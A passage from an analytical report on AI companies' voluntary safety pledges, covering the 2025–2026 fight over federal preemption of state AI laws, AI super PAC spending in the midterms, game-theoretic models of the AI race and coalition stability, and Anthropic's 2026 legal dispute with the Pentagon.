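The model includes only the developers' earnings, so under it carelessness is desirable in a race with a 30 percent chance of disaster. That would be absurd if the disaster also hurt the public. The result about penalties is more useful, because officials can use existing laws against a company that misleads people about its safety practices. A law that prevented states from investigating AI companies could reduce both the pressure to make pledges and the means of enforcing them.

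### The campaign for federal preemption

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz backed the moratorium, according to Fast Company Middle East. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was sure to fail.

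The companies soon tried again. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were lobbying the White House and Congress that August, after five states had passed significant AI laws. In *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Quinlan (2025) reported that Republican lawmakers circulated new preemption language in November. In a letter, Senator Markey's office urged Democrats to oppose the annual defense bill if it included a moratorium. Congress passed the bill without one.

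President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

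Preemption needed Democratic votes, and House proposals became narrower. A bipartisan draft in June would have displaced state laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. It would have displaced only laws on developing AI, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The White House was meanwhile discussing a trade in which Congress would pass preemption in return for support for a child online safety law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) noted that broad preemption could limit investigations like the one a group of state attorneys general had just opened into OpenAI.

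The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, covered only developers of the largest models. It would have stopped states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after the midterms, Trahan announced a rewrite that would preserve any state law more protective than the bill. Lawyers call this kind of national minimum a floor, and a law that stops states from going further a ceiling.

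The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), one of the trade associations behind the campaign, also fought state bills individually. It asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. In July, Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising the FRONTIER Act, and CCIA was not among them.

Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz, told Bloomberg Government in August 2025 that states were driving innovation away. Two days after the 2026 midterms, it was calling on the new Congress to set AI safety standards, as Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. The timing fits the view that companies make concessions when the threat of law grows. But a group can want federal standards because they might displace state ones, so its aims may not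 have changed much.

### The argument over one national rule

A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state. If one state requires an expensive test, the developer will probably run it for everyone, so voters in the other 49 states live under a rule they had no say in. If two states require different reports on the same model, the developer must write both, and startups may not be able to afford the lawyers that large companies can. Leading the Future, the network of super PACs that supports preemption, adds that policies which "stifle innovation" could help China win the AI race, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

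CCIA's economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, an estimate that rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131.

Critics answer that the companies have mostly asked Congress to remove state rules before it writes national ones. Markey warned in his letter that a moratorium could block state protections against deepfakes and harms to children. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) quoted Senator Brian Schatz making a similar argument for a bill to prohibit preemption altogether. Public Citizen, in *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections*, objected to making federal benefits depend on states weakening their laws. The privacy group EPIC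 argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Trahan's floor would address the complaint about lost protections but leave the patchwork of state laws largely in place. A strict ceiling would give companies the uniformity they ask for but subject them to demanding federal rules, so their response to one would help show their motives. If the patchwork is their main concern, they should accept those rules in exchange for a single standard. A company that wants preemption only when the federal rules are light is trying to avoid regulation.

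### The money in the midterms

Companies can also try to make a law less likely by influencing who gets elected. In the example above, a company that used political spending to cut the chance of a law from 50 to 20 percent would no longer benefit from its pledge.

By August 2026, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) was describing Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helps to fund, as a $140 million network. Public First Action, an opposing group that Anthropic backs, said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Both sides ran separate super PACs for Republicans and Democrats.

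The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, according to Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarized. Leading the Future opposed Bores, who lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher told the two AI companies behind the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

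In the general election, the most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan put total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats and noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

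The election results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Many of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races might have lost anyway, because Democrats won clear majorities in both chambers. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where a donation can't change the winner but may earn goodwill. The spending against Bores may have been partly a warning to other legislators, and there is no way to count any bills they decided not to write because of it.

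Anthropic doesn't fit the simplest version of this view, in which companies make voluntary pledges to avoid legislation. It has made safety pledges but has also donated money to make legislation more likely. It may hope to shape the law instead. A company that already runs expensive safety tests would lose little from a law requiring them, while its less careful rivals would lose more. But this explanation looks a lot like a desire to raise rivals' costs, and a company that sincerely believed in regulation would make the same donations.

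### What the new Congress changes

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, gave them 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, with a few seats not yet counted, and predicted many more AI bills in Congress and the states. *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) predicted stiff opposition from the Trump administration. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, pointed out that the president can veto anything Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so on WilmerHale's numbers Democrats would need about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate.

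A strict federal law is therefore unlikely before Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless it is part of a deal. Democrats could offer some preemption of state laws in return for real safety requirements, or attach requirements to a bill that the president needs. The threat of state laws has grown more than the threat of a federal one, because a Democratic Congress is unlikely to pass the broad preemption that companies wanted. A company deciding whether to keep a pledge has more reason to worry about state legislatures than it did in 2025, when Congress came close to barring them from regulating AI for a decade.

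Pledges should become more demanding in 2027 under Segerson and Miceli's model. Maxwell and colleagues' model gives less reason to expect this, because Public First Action and its allies have already raised money and hired staff, so a pledge can no longer deter them from organizing. It might still persuade a legislator.

WilmerHale also expects hearings and subpoenas about how companies test their models, and it advises clients to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments". A pledge creates a record that investigators can compare with what the company actually did. The new Congress may make pledges both more useful and riskier. Companies that follow the advice will probably promise less, in vaguer language, and take more care to keep the promises they have already made.

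## The view that companies want restraint but will not act alone

In January 2026, a moderator at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in AI development if every company and country joined it. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also preferred a slowdown, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" that bound both sides. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* concluded that neither CEO would slow down alone.

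If companies mean it when they say they want restraint, one that declines to sign a safety pledge may want the same thing as the signers. It may decline because it expects competitors to free-ride on its restraint, which might achieve very little if none of them held back. A company that cares only about profit and one whose leaders fear a catastrophe could both hold out for this reason, so holding out is weak evidence of a company's motives. The fearful company may even have more reason to keep pace with its rivals if it expects them to be less careful with the same technology.

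This would also explain why people at these companies ask governments for limits that their employers haven't adopted. The staff letter of July 2026 called on Washington to support tools for pacing AI development but, as Fortune noted, did not ask any company to slow down. If the view is right, a company will change its position when enough others change theirs, even if its products, its leaders and the threat of legislation stay the same.

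### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma if each does better by skipping safety tests whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both ran the tests than if neither did. They are in an assurance game (or stag hunt) if each would run the tests if it expected the other to, and skips them only because it doubts the other will. An agreement to run the tests needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company will break it even if it fully trusts its rival. In an assurance game, good evidence that the rival is complying can be enough.

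People's beliefs about the risk of disaster can turn one game into the other. Suppose developers A and B can each race to build a very powerful system or pause. The first to build it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both pause, neither gains or loses anything. A developer that races alone is certain to win, and if both race, they have equal chances. But any race may end in a disaster in which each loses 90.

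If the chance of disaster is 5 percent, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5:

| A's gain, B's gain | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses or not, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of disaster is 20 percent, the numbers change:

| A's gain, B's gain | B pauses | B races |
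| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

A now prefers to pause if B pauses, but still prefers to race if B races. So there are two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race. In each, neither company can do better by changing only its own choice.

The game changes when the chance of disaster passes W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a disaster. That threshold is 10 percent here, and it would be 1 percent if a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses a similar model to argue that rivals could keep an agreement at much lower levels of risk than people tend to assume.

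Even in an assurance game, a company needs some confidence that its rival will cooperate. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper written at OpenAI, compares what a company expects to get from cooperating and from defecting, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. By this comparison, A in the second table should pause if it thinks B is more than 44 percent likely to pause. If the chance of disaster were 12 percent, that threshold would be about 81 percent. A greater fear of losing would also raise the threshold, to 62 percent if the loser lost 30 instead of 10. But it would not turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a company whose rival has paused is in no danger of losing.

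Askell and colleagues listed five things that make cooperation more likely. Trust is one, and the other four correspond to the four outcomes in the tables: a bigger gain if both cooperate, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that defects alone, and a worse result if both defect. For example, OpenAI promised in 2018 that if a careful rival got close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. A rival that believed this promise would have less to lose by being careful. The same list helps explain why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, since regulators, courts and customers already make unsafe products expensive for them.

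Some economists think the prisoner's dilemma is the right description after all. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that competing powers care about how capable their AI is relative to their opponent's. They feel the danger of falling behind immediately, while any loss of control over AI would come later. Leaders who discount that future danger will behave as in the first table, whatever the true risk.

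Even in the second table, companies have little reason to pause alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that if a rival is going to race anyway, a company that waits faces the same risk of catastrophe and gives up its chance of winning. Someone who thinks disaster is likely can therefore keep racing without hypocrisy.

A single company that is optimistic about the risks can be enough to start a race. If company A puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent and company B puts it at 5 percent, B will race no matter what A does. A knows that B would break any agreement to hold back, so A races too, even though it would have kept the agreement itself.

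Hassabis's and Amodei's statements at Davos fit either game. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome an enforceable pause, because enforcement would stop both sides from cheating. To tell the two games apart, we would need to know whether their companies would voluntarily stay slow after their rivals had slowed down.

### Models of the race

The tables leave out how much care a racing company takes, which *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models. Each team has a level of skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins the race, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the team's enmity toward the others.

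When μ is 1, a team can make up for any difference in skill by dropping all its precautions. The model's formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, a disaster is less likely when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell when cutting corners would win the race. When everyone's skill is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

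Teams in this model choose their safety levels without making or enforcing any agreement, so transparency can't help them detect violations. This limits the model's use as an argument against transparency pledges. The model does suggest that companies should be more willing to reveal whether they are following safety procedures than how close they are to overtaking each other.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a many-round race between careful and careless developers. Han and some of the same colleagues later added safety promises to this model. The 2019 version has the same middle range of risk, in which carelessness spreads even though developers would earn more in total by being careful.

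That range exists because careless developers beat careful ones when they compete. Suppose half of a developer's rivals are careful and half are careless. A careful developer splits the prize with a careful rival and gets nothing against a careless one, so it averages a quarter of the prize. A careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful rival and splits it with a careless one, so it averages three quarters. It also finishes races faster, but it may lose everything in a disaster. If it moves s times as fast and the chance of disaster is p, carefulness spreads only when s(1 − p) is less than one third. But developers earn more in total by being careful whenever s(1 − p) is less than 1.

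The model also includes developers that start careful and then copy their rival's previous move. When the chance of disaster is 60 percent, these developers and the careful ones do well in a very long race, where ordinary earnings matter more than the final prize. In a short race for a huge prize, the careless developers beat both. Executives who expect to compete for decades therefore have more reason to match each other's restraint than executives who think someone is about to win permanently.

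*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a similar game and found that falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. In any single round, the unsafe choice was worth more points. Over the whole race, two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Being safe was therefore better for both once the risk of disaster passed about 13 percent. Players who fall behind may gamble partly because they have less to lose.

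The number of companies matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyzes firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and disaster becomes more likely. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

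*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profits and can speed up or slow down development at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the leading company's technology is ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

For example, suppose that developing at full speed makes a company's profits grow by 20 percent a year, that a rival at full speed takes away 10 points of this, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. If both companies slow down to match it, each gives up 5 points of growth a year, half of 20 − 10. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 10 points, half of 20. If the risk is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety research, there are three possible situations:

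- Below a 5 percent risk of disaster per year, the companies race.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, they may either race or both keep pace with safety research.
- Above 10 percent, they can't both race forever, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

The middle range works like an assurance game. The top range has no equivalent in the tables for A and B, where one company racing is enough to create all of the risk and pausing alone achieves nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on the most advanced technology, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer until its rival catches up. Companies may disagree about acting alone because they disagree about how long their own restraint would reduce the risk.

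### Coalitions that need no enforcer

With more than two companies, some can restrain themselves while others free-ride. Economists worked out when this can last by studying price cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models identical firms, some of which form a cartel and produce less to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell as much as they like at the higher price, so they always earn more than members. The paper quotes George Stigler's remark that firms give the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

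A cartel can survive this because a member that leaves also lowers the price. D'Aspremont and colleagues called a cartel internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. A cartel that meets both conditions is self-enforcing. They proved that such a cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite, but it may be small. In their main example, the stable cartel has three members however large the industry is. With six firms, members earn about 7 percent more than they would with no cartel, and outsiders earn about 14 percent more. A member that left would earn only about 6 percent more, so it does better by staying.

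In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett applied this reasoning to countries, which no higher authority can force to keep a treaty. He found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reports that, under assumptions common in later work, a stable agreement has at most four members, however many countries there are.

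The same logic applies to AI developers. Suppose there are six identical labs. When one restrains itself, all six gain 1, but the lab that does so also loses 3.5. No lab will do this alone, because its net loss would be 2.5. A group of signers will act only if its members gain more than they lose.

The "Basic case" column shows what each signer and each outsider would get. The other two columns add complications.

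| Signers | Basic case | Outsiders take business | Two more labs never sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −0.5 and 3 | −2 and 4.5 | −3 and 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 and 4 | −0.5 and 6 | −1.5 and 6 |
| 5 | 1.5 and 5 | 1 and 7.5 | 0 and 7.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 and 9 |

In the basic case, four of the six labs sign. Each signer gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, and each holdout gets 4. If a signer left, the other three would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the one that left would get nothing. If a holdout joined, it would get 1.5 instead of 4. An agreement among five can't last, because any signer could leave while the other four carried on, and get 4 instead of 1.5.

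All six labs have the same costs and want the others to slow down just as much. The two holdouts care no less about safety than the other four.

A company that shows restraint often loses customers as well. In the second case, each outsider takes 0.5 from each signer. With four signers and two outsiders, each signer loses another 1 and ends up at −0.5, so five must sign instead of four. With five, each signer gets 5 − 3.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the only holdout gets 5 + 2.5 = 7.5.

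If there are also two labs that will never sign, perhaps because they are in another country or their owners don't believe in the danger, the signers benefit only if all six of the original labs sign. With five signers there would be three outsiders, and each signer would get exactly 0. Each of the six therefore has a veto. A lab that notices this can ask for weaker terms or special treatment, and the other five may agree because they would get nothing without that lab. If five labs never signed instead of two, even an agreement among all six would be worthless to its members.

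Outside competition makes the coalition larger because it increases what labs give up by restraining themselves. The stable coalition is the smallest one that is worthwhile for its members, since any additional member could leave without ending it. As the sacrifice grows, that minimum rises until no coalition is large enough. When the sacrifice is small, too few labs sign. If each signatory gave up 1.5 instead of 3.5, only two labs would sign, and all six together would get 9 out of a possible 27.

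### Changing the terms

A minimum-participation rule brings an agreement into force only after a set number of parties have signed. In the basic case, if the rule requires all six labs to sign, a lab that refuses gets 0 instead of free-riding, so each prefers to sign and get 2.5. A lab that fears acting alone can also sign early safely, because it doesn't have to restrain itself until the others have joined.

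Labs may drop the rule if one of them refuses to sign, because the other five can still get 1.5 each by going ahead without it. A lab that expects this will refuse. A threshold of four is believable because three signers would lose by going ahead, but it leaves two labs free-riding. A threshold of six is believable when two labs never sign, because five signers would gain nothing.

Signers can also pay others to join. With four signers in the basic case, a fifth lab would need at least 2.5 to offset what it loses by joining. Its restraint is worth 1 to each of the four, so they can pay it 2.5 and still gain 1.5 in total. But each of the four would rather be the lab that gets paid, so one may leave and wait for an offer unless they have bound themselves to stay. Payments between competitors to slow down would also interest antitrust authorities, even if made as shared computing or research.

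Punishing outsiders is another option. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, and that trade restrictions severe enough to do this may not be credible. The closest equivalent for AI might be chip and cloud companies refusing to serve a developer that stays out. They would have to turn away a large customer, so the developer might doubt that they would do it.

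Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating without an outside enforcer. Suppose two developers each earn 2 units of profit a year while both hold back. If one cheats, it earns 3 a year until the other notices and stops cooperating, and then both earn 0. If noticing takes a year, holding back is worthwhile for a company that values next year's profits at least a third as much as this year's. If it takes four years, the company must value next year's profits at least 76 percent as much. And if a company might win the race outright by cheating, there may be no later years in which to punish it.

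Kamijo and Nakanishi found that larger price cartels can also hold together when firms look ahead and the cartel can adjust its price to influence outsiders. Companies that sign a safety pledge with fixed terms cannot respond to an outsider in this way without abandoning the pledge.

Fudenberg and Koh also studied the case where companies keep new models secret until release. A company that breaks the agreement can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead because both have the same top speed. In the earlier example, with future profits discounted by 15 percent a year and a 5.5 percent annual risk of disaster, their formula implies that companies can hold development to the pace of safety research only if they learn of each other's models within about one year. With a 7.5 percent risk, they can tolerate a delay of about six years. Above 10 percent, they can maintain restraint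 however long the delay, though they may still end up racing.

Better monitoring can also backfire. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company that stops developing can't start again, and only further development adds to the risk. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, both stop before the technology passes a certain level, because each knows that its own stop will persuade the other. If detection is slow, they may keep developing until disaster strikes. But if each company also suspects that the other might never stop, somewhat faster detection can tempt it to wait for the other to stop first. Only still faster detection removes that temptation.

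Both papers thus support giving outside inspectors detailed access to models before release. Anthropic has unilaterally committed to giving evaluators such access. This could reassure its rivals, but it gives Anthropic no information about what those rivals are doing.

### How real labs differ

Real labs differ in size, which affects who free-rides. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) uses a standard model to show that a country joins a climate agreement only if the other members' combined population is no more than twice its own. If four countries have populations of 50, 30, 20 and 10 million, the first two can form an agreement. The third won't join, because their combined 80 million is more than twice its 20 million, and the fourth won't join for the same reason. If a small country joined, it would have to cut its own emissions a lot, while the others would cut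 theirs only a little more in response.

A small AI developer is in a similar position, since its signature has little effect on what larger ones do. It may also need speed more than they do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that is behind keeps racing even in the equilibrium where the two companies eventually cooperate, and the leader decides whether to wait for it. The leader waits only if safety research isn't too far behind. Otherwise, waiting would sacrifice too much growth and still leave the leader exposed to a disaster.

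Differences between members can make an agreement look more impressive than it is. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* describes research in which large coalitions formed only when they included countries that suffered little from pollution and gained a lot by causing it, and these countries contributed little to the common effort. A long list of signatories to an AI pledge may likewise include companies that give up almost nothing by signing.

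Labs can also hide what they do, or honestly disagree about whether it breaks an agreement. Askell and colleagues warned that a company may neglect safety unintentionally because it fails to foresee the consequences of spending too little, and that a vague agreement makes it unclear what counts as breaking it. A company that promised "adequate" testing could cut it by a tenth each year without clearly defecting. Rivals who suspected this might cut their own testing, and each company could sincerely blame the others.

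The models mostly assume that everyone agrees on the risk, but real executives disagree, and each has an incentive to believe whatever estimate lets the company continue. New evidence could also change companies' incentives. A frightening accident might convince enough of them that the risk is high enough to justify keeping an agreement, while a few quiet years might convince them that it isn't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the related argument that countries may prefer a moratorium out of self-interest if they expect uncontrolled AI to be harmful enough.

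A greater danger doesn't always bring companies or countries together. In *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), the threat of a climate tipping point strengthens free-riding and shrinks the stable coalition. A company may likewise respond to bad news about AI by hoping even more that its competitors will slow down.

If companies hold back because they fear acting alone, voluntary commitments should fail suddenly. In the basic six-lab case, the agreement is worth keeping while all four signers stay, but once one leaves, it is worthless to the other three. Some companies' safety policies already allow them to relax their commitments if a competitor does. Such a clause protects a careful company from being undercut, but it also means that one defection can lead to others.

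Companies can easily abuse this view, because any of them can say it would slow down if everyone else did. A company that means it should be willing to sign a pledge that takes effect only when all its main competitors have signed and inspectors can check compliance, since it would give up nothing until then. A company could still reasonably refuse because it objected to the terms or doubted the inspectors, but it could no longer say that it was only waiting for the others.

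## The view that leaders' beliefs and staff pressure decide

Anthropic's founders gave up good jobs at OpenAI partly over safety. Dario Amodei left in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually joined him, according to Contrary Research. He has said the group believed that larger models would keep improving, but that size alone wouldn't give them good values. People who start a company for that reason may accept losses that hired managers would not, especially if shareholders can't fire them.

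Staff who worry about safety can lead a company to keep a safety pledge even when its chief executive doesn't share their worries. Suppose the pledge costs the company $50 million a year, and dropping it would drive away ten researchers who are each worth $8 million a year more than their replacements. The company would lose $80 million a year to save $50 million, so it keeps the pledge. The researchers' beliefs give the company a commercial reason to do so, but that reason depends on who works there rather than on what the company sells.

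Differences in belief could explain why Anthropic quit ITI over chip exports while OpenAI stayed, and why Elon Musk endorsed California's SB 1047, which would have applied to his own company.

### Research on executives and employees

Chin, Hambrick and Treviño studied 249 US chief executives in *Political Ideologies of CEOs* (2013). They used each executive's political donations in the ten years before taking the job to measure how liberal or conservative they were, and compared this with the company's record on social responsibility. Companies with liberal leaders did more for social responsibility, especially when the leader had a lot of power over other executives. Liberal leaders also kept up these efforts after poor financial results, while conservative leaders made them only when the company could afford to. So some leaders' commitments seem to survive bad years. But a board that already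 wanted such policies may have hired a liberal to carry them out.

Leaders with strong convictions don't necessarily favor safety rules. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed technology entrepreneurs and found that they were liberal on taxes, trade and social issues but conservative on regulation. Computer science students at Stanford leaned the same way relative to biology students, although few had a company to protect. If that pattern holds for AI, most founders who act on their beliefs will resist regulation.

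An executive's donations are also an imperfect measure of belief. Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele, in *Campaign Contributions over CEOs' Careers* (2013), followed 1,556 people who led S&P 500 companies between 1991 and 2008 and found that leading a company made them give more. Some of what Greg Brockman and Amodei gave to the rival AI political networks may likewise be due to their positions as company leaders.

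In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Belfield reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and attributed their successes to a shared culture and to employers' demand for a small pool of skilled people. In the best-known case, thousands of Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. Reviews like this probably make activism look more effective than it is, because failed campaigns get less attention.

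OpenAI's staff showed much more power in November 2023, after the board fired Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many held shares they hoped to sell, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. A researcher's threat to quit over safety is weaker, since the other frontier developers are in the same race.

### The Pentagon dispute

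In early 2026, Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon wanted from all its AI suppliers. This was a lot like holding out on a collective position, although each company negotiated separately.

Most of this account comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor block a use it disliked.

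That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Starting in December, Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. On February 26, he gave an example in his public *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He did not rule out autonomous weapons forever, and offered to help make them more reliable. He also said Anthropic would help with the handover if the Pentagon preferred another supplier.

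The Pentagon objected that a supplier shouldn't get to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Michael later testified that Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company in real time whenever they needed an exception. If he described the proposal accurately, it would be a serious problem in a war.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. He said that if the company did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.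 The formal designation is dated March 3, yet Michael emailed Amodei the next morning about a possible contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company sued in two courts.

In California, Lin blocked the government's actions in March and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model, and argued only that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

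The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the needs of a military at war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI models and the government's distrust of the vendor could justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

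The two rulings are about what the government may do, so neither settles whether Anthropic acted out of conviction. But the California case made public months of private correspondence, which is better evidence of motive than the company's press releases.

### What it cost, and who took sides

The $200 million contract was small. Spread evenly over two years, it comes to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 percent of the $16.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026 reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

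The government's retaliation threatened much more. Anthropic told the California court that it could lose half or more of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had reason to emphasize the worst case because it was seeking the court's protection. Lin's injunction prevented some of the damage, and some agencies wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, enough to start using it within weeks. But Anthropic was still warning investors in October that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

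OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. More than 100 Google workers had already asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for similar limits on military use of Google's models, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's trade association, ITI, also supported Anthropic in court. OpenAI's position therefore looks different depending on whether one considers its contract, its trade association or its staff.

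The Pentagon dispute is some evidence against the idea that staff pressure decides. Employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic objected to the Pentagon's demands, or at least worked for leaders who did, but only Anthropic's leaders refused the deal. Staff may have influenced the safeguards that OpenAI negotiated, but they didn't stop the company from replacing a competitor whose stand they supported.

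### Letters and departures

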